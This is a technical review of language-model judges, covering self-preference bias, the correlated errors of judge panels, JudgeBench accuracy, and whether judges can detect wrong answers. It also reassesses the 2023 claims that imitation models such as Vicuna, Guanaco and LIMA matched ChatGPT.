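| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. The score can't show which of the two judges is biased. It would be about 21% even if GPT-4o split its verdicts evenly and Gemini chose its own student 70% of the time. A score near zero doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are fair either, since they may share a preference.

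The effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was 2.8%. The effect grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data.

The teachers could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. The students had evidently inherited stylistic habits that affected their teachers' verdicts.

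Another experiment bears directly on the parity claims of 2023. The researchers had GPT-4 judge human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from an imitation model such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 wrongly chose the imitation model's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, with a gap of 17.8 points between the two error rates. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points. Length bias may account for some of the gap, since Vicuna learned to write long answers.

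GPT-4 may therefore have favoured Vicuna over Google's Bard. But ChatGPT, like GPT-4, is an OpenAI model, and Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the bias helped ChatGPT or Vicuna when GPT-4 compared them.

### Panels of judges

One remedy is to combine judges from different companies. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) used three small models that judged separately: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It pooled their verdicts by vote for factual questions, where an answer was either correct or incorrect, and averaged their scores on a five-point scale for Arena-Hard's prompts.

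| Judge | Kappa with people, Natural Questions | Kappa, TriviaQA | Kappa, HotpotQA | Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Best single panel member | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Panel | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The panel cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4 Turbo and did better than GPT-4 on every test. But on the factual questions it barely improved on its best member, and most of its lead came from GPT-4's poor performance. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.63 to 0.73. The researchers all worked at Cohere, which also supplied a member of the panel and the human judgments on factual questions.

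Pooling judges' scores made them more even-handed. On one set of questions, each judge scored its own answers more generously than any other judge scored them. Across the models tested on another set, the panel's errors had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. If one of three judges gives its own company's model 9 extra points, averaging reduces the advantage to 3, but a model with no relative on the panel still gets no extra points. If all three judges give 9 extra points to longer answers, averaging doesn't reduce that advantage.

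How much a panel helps depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, with the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

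The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of this quality would almost never all make the same mistake.

Kohli also tested the panel on pairs of answers from RewardBench. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, but its best member reached 95.5%. A developer who didn't have the correct answers to check against wouldn't know which member was best, so a panel can still be the safer choice. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, as the errors of Claude and Gemini were more closely correlated than those of the two OpenAI models.

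*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual combination. The company behind a model did matter more here, with an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. A panel with few effective votes can therefore still be useful, but adding another prompt for the same model contributes little.

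Choosing judges that make different mistakes may work better than choosing the most accurate ones for a panel. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points because the judges they replaced had largely made the same mistakes as the others. The gain is small, and finding the right replacements required questions that people had already labelled.

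## Whether judges can tell a correct answer from a wrong one

A judge can ignore the order, length and source of two answers and still prefer the incorrect one, because that answer sounds convincing and the judge misses the mistake.

One of Zheng and colleagues' test questions asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The answer is 19 (14 negative numbers, zero and four positive ones). One assistant gave that answer without showing any working. The other split the problem into two cases, found that x lies between −15 and 5, and listed the integers from −14 to 4, but miscounted them as 20. GPT-4 judged 20 correct and gave the second assistant the win. A hurried reader might have done the same, since every step except the last is right.

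Tan and colleagues propose that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" should rank above "1+1=2", because it is wrong but responds to the question, while "1+1=2" is true but irrelevant. The MT-Bench prompt does not put its criteria in any such order. The order is hard to apply to long answers that are mostly right, such as Vicuna's explanation of bond purchases, which contains a mistake about interest rates.

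### Ten mathematics questions

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in both orders. GPT-4 failed if it called a wrong answer correct.

| What GPT-4 had to do | Failures |
|---|---|
| Compare the answers, using the standard prompt | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem first, then compare | 6 of 20 |
| Compare the answers with its own solution from a separate call | 3 of 20 |

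The drop from 14 failures to 3 is probably real, but ten questions are too few to show that a separate solution works better than solving the problem first.

A failure in this test doesn't always mean the wrong assistant won, because sometimes both answers were wrong. In one problem, a customer buys books costing $100, $90 and $90. The assistants gave totals of $115 and $295. GPT-4 wrote that 100 + 90 + 90 = 295 and called the second answer correct. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the problem without the assistants' answers, it gave the correct total, $280.

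GPT-4 also solved the inequality correctly on its own. When told to solve it independently before judging, however, it repeated the second assistant's working almost word for word, including the miscount. A worked solution in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat the same steps and mistakes. In a separate call, it has no wrong answer to copy, which probably explains why a separately written reference helps even when the judge writes it.

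Later judges have a similar weakness. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, with two of its sets of models, the judge took a shortcut in 92% to 100% of the cases where it wrongly accepted a solution to a programming contest problem. Most often, the judge's explanation restated claims made for the solution as if the judge had checked them.

### How JudgeBench works

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench's 350 pairs from difficult questions with known answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and they kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. A second model checked the marking so that a right answer in an unexpected format did not count as wrong. The set contains 154 pairs on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

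GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so they are similar in style. They are also similar in length, averaging 562 tokens for correct answers and 561 for incorrect ones. A preference for long answers or a particular model's writing therefore does little to help a judge pick the correct answer.

GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, more than twice what random guessing would achieve. A judge has to pick the correct answer in both orders, so one that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. Tan and colleagues therefore understate the result when they describe it as only slightly better than random guessing. GPT-4o was still wrong or inconsistent on more than four pairs in ten.

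Reasoning at greater length helped. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest.

Choosing questions on which GPT-4o was inconsistent also made the test especially hard for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% when judging GPT-4o's answers, but 44.8% on a second set built from its own answers. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on the second set, so Claude's answers were also somewhat harder to judge in general.

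### Comparing the scores from 2024 and 2026

In the 2026 study of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct answer on 96.4% of JudgeBench pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6% and GPT-4o on 66.7%. GPT-4o's score is ten points higher than in the original JudgeBench paper, probably in large part because Norman and colleagues scored the judges differently, using one verdict per pair. With this method, a judge whose verdict depends on the order of the answers still gets credit when the order used favours the correct one.

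The separately measured flip rates allow a rough conversion. On pairs where the judge flips, a single verdict earns credit about half the time, while the original rule gives none. Subtracting half the flip rate from the 2026 score therefore gives an estimate of the score under the original rule.

| Judge | One verdict per pair | Flip rate | Estimate under the original rule | Score in the original paper |
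|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 2.0% | 95% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 2.2% | 95% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.5% | 88% | |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 10.5% | 76% | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 38.0% | 49% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | not measured | | 56.6% |

The estimate for GPT-4o-mini is within two points of its original score, which suggests the conversion is reasonable. The best judges' scores hardly drop, so the scoring does not explain their lead over GPT-4o.

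The 2026 percentages also seem to leave out pairs where the judge named no winner. If the two answers are equally likely to be correct, a score of 96.4% should give a kappa of about 0.93, but Norman and colleagues report 0.84 for Gemini. Leaving about 5% of pairs undecided would explain the gap. Even if those pairs count as errors, Gemini and Claude Opus would both score a little over 90% under the original rule.

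Several models in the study, including GPT-5.4, might have scored higher with their full reasoning. But JudgeBench has been public since 2024 and draws on public question sets, so newer models may have been trained on some of the answers, which would inflate their scores. Tan and colleagues suspected this kind of contamination in the older RewardBench, where the best models had reached 97% on reasoning questions.

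High scores are no longer limited to the largest commercial models. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports JudgeBench scores of up to 93.5 for Kimi-K3 and 90.9 for Qwen 3.6-27B, both open models, though its scoring may differ again.

The judges' agreement with people would not have predicted their JudgeBench scores. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with MT-Bench's human raters on 83% to 85% of pairs, but their JudgeBench scores ranged from 67% to 96%. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A developer who chose it for its agreement with people would have a poor judge of hard factual questions.

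### Must a judge be as able as the models it judges?

A common argument holds that a judge must be at least as able as the models it compares:

1. Without a reference, a judge can recognise a correct answer only by working out the answer itself.
2. A weaker model cannot work out some answers that a stronger model can.
3. On those questions, the weaker model therefore cannot tell whether the stronger model is right.

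*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) adopts the idea behind the first step as a hypothesis: "to grade, one must first be able to answer". The usual reply is that checking can be easier than solving. For example, solving MT-Bench's equation 4x³ − 9x − 14 = 0 takes some work, but anyone can confirm x = 2 by substitution. The paper accepts this and limits its claim to questions that have a single answer and that a judge can't check against outside evidence or with a quick check, such as looking at the units.

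Tan and colleagues compared the two abilities by having models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the answers.

| Model | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging | All questions, solving | All questions, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 64.6% | 64.3% |
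| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 40.3% | 47.1% |

The paper concludes that judging ability is highly correlated with solving ability. The overall scores are close partly because differences between subjects cancel out. All three models were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and worse at judging code than at writing it, as was the fourth model tested, Llama 3.1 405B. Finding a subtle bug in a program without running it may be harder than writing a correct program. Guessing also helps a judge choosing between two answers more than a solver facing ten options, so equal percentages don't mean equal ability.

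The 2026 scores are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, and the judges that scored about 96% are much stronger models, so their success is expected under the argument. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 3 8B are weaker than GPT-4o but still picked the correct answer on 68% and 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But they may have been able to solve some of the questions themselves, so these scores don't show that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

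Tan and colleagues also suggest that developers can train a weak model to judge a stronger one. A reward model that the company Skywork built from Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 40.9% as a judge. But the 21-point gap overstates the reward model's advantage. Its verdict cannot change with the order of the two answers, so it would score 50% by guessing, while Llama 3.1 8B would score 25%.

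### Expert questions in late 2026

A judge much more capable than the model it assesses can still fail if it lacks the information needed to check the answer. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells and computed the correct answers from 45,441 experimental records. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, answered each question through six systems. One relied on the model's memory, four searched the literature in different ways, and one could also query a database. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct. Three judges then marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

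| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, with the answer key | Correct answers rejected, with the key | Wrong answers accepted, without the key | Correct answers rejected, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% | 16.6% | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 7.3% | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Claude's verdicts were right 99.4% of the time with the answer key and 84.9% without it. The second figure is only 5.3 points better than the 79.6% that a judge would have scored by rejecting every answer. Giving Claude up to eight retrieved passages instead of the key raised its accuracy only to 86.1%, because a few passages can't confirm a median calculated from hundreds of experiments.

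Claude was most easily misled by answers from the database system. Without the answer key, it accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers and estimated the system's accuracy at 66.4%, when it was actually 52.6%. Seeing the queries and their results helped Claude catch some errors, such as calculating a mean instead of a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers. Both open judges even got the ranking wrong without the key, giving first place to the system that answered from memory, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct.

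A good reference can make up for a judge's lack of ability, at least when the judge only has to make a pass-or-fail decision. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) gave judges a reference solution and had them pass or fail each proof. The best cheap open models did statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost.

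Awarding partial credit for a proof is harder. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted subtle errors in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions to be graded from 0 to 7. Two experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, and none of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert grades that closely. The set is small and deliberately difficult, but the results suggest that models that can solve olympiad problems do not necessarily mark them carefully.

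A strong judge can give credit for unfinished work even when it is given the correct answer. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared how GPT-5.5 and a rule-based program marked 997 mathematics responses, and one of its authors reviewed disagreements. GPT-5.5 had passed eight responses that stopped before giving a final answer. The program had wrongly marked 21 of the 22 reviewed cases in which it could not read an answer, for example because the same value appeared in a different algebraic form.

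A judge may also do better with a more specific question than "is this correct?" In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated explanations of why a system had denied a request, and gave 84% to 89% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. When one explanation named changes that would get the request approved and another didn't, GPT-6 Luna rated the useful one higher for correctness only 62% of the time, with ties counted as half. When it was asked whether those exact changes would work, the figure rose to 97%. The specific question helped Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker judge, much less, raising its figure from 56% to 67%.

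## What the early claims of parity with ChatGPT showed

In the spring of 2023, several research groups built open chatbots within days and reported that they came close to ChatGPT. The best-known claim was that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's performance, and Guanaco was soon reported to reach 99.3%. Gudibande and colleagues write that such claims led many people to believe that the top AI companies would soon lose their competitive advantage. The ChatGPT in these comparisons ran on GPT-3.5, now an old model, so the claims are mainly of historical interest. They show what is needed, beyond a preference test, to conclude that one model is as good as another.

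The argument has four premises:

1. The test questions resemble what people really ask chatbots.
2. The judge prefers the better answer.
3. The score is close enough to the rival's to count as "about as good".
4. A model that does this well on the test would do equally well on other tasks.

Without the last premise, a developer can still claim parity on the kinds of questions tested. But a claim like "90% of ChatGPT's quality" suggests much more, and depends on all four premises.

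### A score of 99.3%

Guanaco began as a demonstration that a large language model could be fine-tuned with much less memory. Fine-tuning every weight of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes more than 780 gigabytes of graphics memory. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) stored the original weights in four bits each instead of 16, froze them, and trained only a small set of added weights. Training then fitted in 48 gigabytes, and a single professional graphics processor finished it in 24 hours.

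Guanaco's training text came from Open Assistant, a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). Dettmers and colleagues kept only the top-ranked reply at each point in a conversation, which left 9,209 examples, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. Guanaco was therefore trained without a reward model or reinforcement learning, although its examples were chosen using human rankings.

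Guanaco was also not meant to be an imitation model, since the project that collected its training data forbade text from GPT models. Some may have been included anyway. Kilcher and colleagues admit that some volunteers may have used automated tools, and when asked the time, Guanaco begins its reply with "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model", a phrase familiar from ChatGPT.

Dettmers and colleagues had GPT-4 score Guanaco's and ChatGPT's answers to the 80 questions from the Vicuna evaluation out of ten, in both orders. Guanaco-65B scored below ChatGPT when ChatGPT's answers came first (96.7% of ChatGPT's points) and above it when its own came first (101.9%). The average was 99.3%, with a 95% margin of error of 4.4 percentage points either way.

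A relative score, such as Vicuna's 92%, doesn't show how often a model wins, so the team also had GPT-4 pick a winner or declare a tie. Guanaco-65B beat ChatGPT more often than it lost, by a margin of 16% of all comparisons, which is a win rate of 58% if a tie counts as half a win. Guanaco was therefore ahead when GPT-4 chose between answers directly, although its relative score was level with ChatGPT's or slightly lower.

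The results for Vicuna disagree more sharply. It earned 94.9% of ChatGPT's points but had a win rate of 55%. In the study of answer order that used these 80 questions, Vicuna's win rate over ChatGPT had been only 37.5%, averaged over both orders, with GPT-4 as the judge. Different judging prompts, and perhaps a different treatment of ties, may explain the gap. Since Vicuna's win rate fell on both sides of 50% with the same judge and questions, these results are a poor basis for deciding whether it was "about as good".

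### Ratings from people and from GPT-4

Dettmers and colleagues recommend Elo ratings over relative scores, because nobody can say exactly what 8 out of 10 means. They collected three sets of verdicts. Crowd workers compared the models' answers to the 80 Vicuna questions, with three workers on each comparison. GPT-4 judged answers to the same questions, and then answers to 953 user messages that Open Assistant had held back from its training data. The ratings give these expected win rates over ChatGPT:

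| Model | People, 80 Vicuna questions | GPT-4, 80 Vicuna questions | GPT-4, 953 Open Assistant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 90% | 83% |
| Guanaco-65B | 65% | 58% | 49% |
| Guanaco-33B | 63% | 54% | 48% |
| Guanaco-7B | 63% | 38% | 29% |
| Vicuna-13B | 60% | 51% | 39% |
| Guanaco-13B | 58% | 42% | 32% |

Based on human judgments, Guanaco-65B had an Elo rating of 1023 and ChatGPT 916, a 107-point lead that gives Guanaco-65B an expected win rate of 65%. Depending on the column of ratings, Guanaco-65B was clearly better than ChatGPT, somewhat better, or level with it.

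The paper reports GPT-4's ratings on the Vicuna questions with a 95% interval of one point either way. This interval accounts only for the order in which the Elo formula processed the results, which the team shuffled 10,000 times, and not for the choice of questions. With 80 questions, the margin on a win rate near 50% is about 11 percentage points, or roughly 75 rating points, so Guanaco-65B's 58% win rate with GPT-4 as judge does not show that it was better than ChatGPT. With the 953 prompts, the margin is about three percentage points, so 49% is the only one of the three figures precise enough to support a claim of parity on the prompts tested.

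The crowd workers' ranking is hard to believe. They placed Guanaco-7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, third of eight, well ahead of ChatGPT, while GPT-4 placed it last. This model accounts for nearly all the disagreement between the two rankings, which differ on only one of the remaining 21 pairs, ChatGPT and Guanaco-13B.

On single questions, GPT-4 and the majority of the workers agreed much less, with a kappa of 0.25. GPT-4's 66% agreement with the MT-Bench raters corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5. The workers' kappa with one another was 0.42, and it was lower when both models were strong. The researchers also disagreed with one another on many of the answers when they compared ChatGPT and Guanaco-65B themselves.

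GPT-4 rated its own answers at 1348, while people rated them at 1176. These ratings imply that GPT-4 would beat Guanaco-65B in 87% of comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge, and in 71% with human judges. Dettmers and colleagues raise the possibility of bias. Careless human raters could also account for some of the gap, since random choices pull every rating towards the middle. But carelessness probably explains only part of it, because people lowered GPT-4's rating much more than they compressed those of the other seven models, which span 114 points with human raters and 143 with GPT-4.

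Two of Guanaco's answers show how easily readers miss mistakes. Asked to factorise 1,833, it called the number prime and then gave the factors 2 × 3² × 17, which make 306. Dettmers and colleagues point out that both claims are wrong, but their own correction, 3 × 17 × 43, makes 2,193 (the right answer is 3 × 13 × 47). They also present Guanaco's answer to a problem about mowing lawns as an example of accurate working, although it first gives the total as $582 and then correctly calculates $558. If researchers writing about a model's errors can overlook these, crowd workers comparing long answers will overlook many more.

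### How the choice of questions changed the result

With GPT-4 as the judge, ChatGPT ranked fifth of eight on the Vicuna questions and second on the Open Assistant prompts. Dettmers and colleagues conclude that the Vicuna questions favour open models. The Open Assistant set is larger and more varied, includes several languages, and has many prompts that continue an earlier conversation. But it comes from the project that supplied Guanaco's training data, so even the 49% may overstate Guanaco's performance.

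People's votes on answers to their own questions are a better guide to real use. In June 2023, after about 42,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, LMSYS rated Guanaco-33B at 1065 and GPT-3.5 at 1130. These ratings imply that Guanaco-33B would win 41% of comparisons with GPT-3.5, against 63% according to the crowd workers.

The gap was wider on MT-Bench, which has harder questions with follow-ups. GPT-4 gave Guanaco-33B a score of 6.53 out of ten and GPT-3.5 a score of 7.94. Guanaco's average fell by 0.71 points from the first turn to the second, compared with 0.26 for GPT-3.5. The Vicuna evaluation could not reveal this weakness because its questions had no follow-ups. Hugging Face's *leaderboard table 20230619* (2023) lists an MT-Bench win rate of 26% for Guanaco-33B, apparently with GPT-3.5 as the baseline, though ties may not count towards that figure.

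The mix of subjects matters too. These are average win rates on MT-Bench against all the other models in a group of six:

| Category | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| Science | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| Writing | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Coding | 36.9% | 55.0% |
| Extraction | 29.2% | 48.8% |
| Reasoning | 20.1% | 32.6% |
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 63.8% |

Vicuna would have scored close to GPT-3.5 on a test of humanities and science questions, but far behind it on a mathematics test. Gudibande and colleagues' test was also narrower than real use, because they had filtered out code and languages other than English. When they sorted 50 random queries from ShareGPT, 14% were not in English and 16% were about coding, so the filter excluded perhaps three in ten of people's requests to ChatGPT.

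### Did these models show that RLHF was unnecessary?

If Guanaco matched ChatGPT without RLHF, RLHF may add little. Dettmers and colleagues do not draw this conclusion and call for more research, but they did include what looks like a direct test, a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA that Open Assistant had trained with RLHF on the same conversations as Guanaco. It earned 94.9% of ChatGPT's points, compared with 97.8% for Guanaco-33B.

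This comparison is probably worthless. The paper gives Open Assistant's model exactly the same results as Vicuna-13B: 91.2% when ChatGPT's answers came first, 98.7% when they came second, an average of 94.9% and a margin of error of 4.5 points. Two different models are very unlikely to match on all four figures, so somebody may have copied one row into the other. Even if the figures are right, the gap of 2.9 points is smaller than either model's margin of error.

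On MT-Bench, an Open Assistant model of about the same size as Guanaco-33B scored 6.41, close to Guanaco's 6.53. These scores do not settle how Guanaco compares with models trained by RLHF, because the Open Assistant link in Hugging Face's *leaderboard table 20231108* (2023) leads to a version whose name indicates supervised training.

A cleaner experiment compares the same model before and after RLHF. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), people preferred the RLHF version's answers to ordinary requests for help 44% of the time and the supervised version's 30% of the time. If the rest were ties, and each tie counts as half a win, the RLHF version's win rate was 57%. On prompts that tested for harmful answers, people preferred the RLHF version 62% of the time and the supervised version only 5%. A parity test made up mostly of ordinary requests would include few of the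 prompts on which RLHF made the most difference.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a stronger case for doing without RLHF. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They chose 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote another 200 in the tone of a helpful assistant, and took 50 from an existing dataset. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models, which did not include ChatGPT.

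| Rival | LIMA's answer equal or preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% |

The 43% of cases in which LIMA's answer was "equal or preferred" include every tie with GPT-4. People preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%, so with ties as half a win, LIMA's win rate was between 21.5% and 43%. Counting ties in full would raise GPT-4's figure too. If 20 of the 43 points were ties, GPT-4's answer would be equal or preferred in 77% of cases, and the two models' figures would add up to 120%. With 300 prompts, the margin of error is a little under six points, so the result would show that people preferred GPT-4 even if there were no ties.

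Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people typically preferred GPT-4 and Claude to LIMA. Others were less careful, including a survey from August 2023, *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models*, which describes LIMA as having "only a small gap" to those two models. As the judge, GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time.

LIMA's success against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, is weak evidence about RLHF because the two started from different base models. The prompts may also have suited LIMA. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. Different people wrote the training and test prompts, but the two groups had been in contact beforehand. Of the 50 test prompts the team examined, 43 had a training example in a related format.

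LIMA was weaker in conversation, failing to follow a request within three exchanges in six of ten trial conversations. After the team added 30 example dialogues to the training set, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. LIMA also gave unsafe replies to about a fifth of 30 sensitive prompts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it was not as robust as a commercial product, because an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

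"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" explains its results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during its original training on text, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. This would explain why fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples worked so well. But it is also a reason to doubt parity with ChatGPT, because a model that gains only a format from fine-tuning knows no more than its base model.

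### Copying style without the knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues tested the claims of parity by training their own imitations of ChatGPT. They gathered about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of this text.

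Three crowd workers compared each answer with ChatGPT's on the 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This figure, like LIMA's, counts all ties in the challenger's favor, but it still surprised the researchers. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more.

The team then ran three tests with fixed answers: MMLU, a set of short programming tasks called HumanEval, and Natural Questions, which asks for facts found on Wikipedia. The imitation models did no better than their base models on any of them, and more imitation data did not help. The problem was clearest on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

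| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After training on general ChatGPT text | After training on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on general ChatGPT outputs lowered the score, but training the 13B model on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test closed almost two thirds of its gap to ChatGPT. Imitation can therefore transfer a narrow skill, though general imitation mostly transferred ChatGPT's way of writing. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

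One question was how actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, improve on the older REINFORCE algorithm. ChatGPT and the imitation model both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct while the imitation model's was completely wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers without expertise miss such errors. That is likely, but their results do not prove it, because the workers judged answers to different questions from those in the tests, and the team did not report how many of the answers to the 255 prompts contained mistakes. The workers may have been right that most of those answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, and the imitation models may have fallen short only on other tasks. A general claim of parity fails under either explanation, but the claim of parity on the 255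 prompts fails only if the workers missed errors in those answers.

The finding that imitation never improves ability is also too strong. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on a dozen datasets. Their results include these:

| Fine-tuning data | MMLU | School mathematics | Coding | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | |
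| ShareGPT conversations | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Open Assistant conversations | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Worked reasoning examples | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| FLAN v2, a collection of language tasks | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 3.2 |

Conversations from ShareGPT added seven points on MMLU and nearly doubled the mathematics score. Part of the MMLU gain may come from learning how to respond to a question, since this test included no worked examples, whereas Gudibande and colleagues supplied five. But Vicuna-7B, also tested with five examples, beat its base model by 12 points after training on all its conversations. Its makers made three passes through 370 million tokens, while the largest imitation run made one pass through 150 million. Enough imitation data can evidently help, but Vicuna-7B still closed only about a third of the gap between its base model and GPT-3.5.

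The other rows show why preference and ability diverged. Training on the Open Assistant conversations, which Guanaco was trained on, raised the win rate against DaVinci003 to 58.1% but barely changed the MMLU and mathematics scores. FLAN v2 produced the best MMLU score and the worst win rate. Guanaco-65B followed the same pattern, scoring 62.2% on MMLU, slightly below its base model's 63.4%. A 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on FLAN v2 scored 63.9% but earned less than half of ChatGPT's points on the Vicuna questions.

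MT-Bench scores show the same contrast. Alpaca-7B was trained on about the same amount of text as a version of Vicuna-7B trained on only 3,000 conversations. Alpaca scored higher on MMLU (40.1% against 37.3%), but GPT-4 gave it 4.54 out of ten on MT-Bench, against 5.95 for Vicuna. Vicuna's developers had chosen the 3,000 conversations from ones in which GPT-4 had replied several times, and GPT-4 was also the judge. Some of Vicuna's higher score may therefore reflect a bias in GPT-4 toward its own style, as well as any real advantage from longer answers and multi-turn training.

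Judges could still detect a better base model when the fine-tuning was the same. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of data, the win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23.5% for Pythia to 57.3% for LLaMA-2, which also had the highest score on every other test. Gudibande and colleagues found that ratings rose with a larger base model but not with more imitation data. Judges were much less reliable when one model's fine-tuning text had taught it to sound better than the other.

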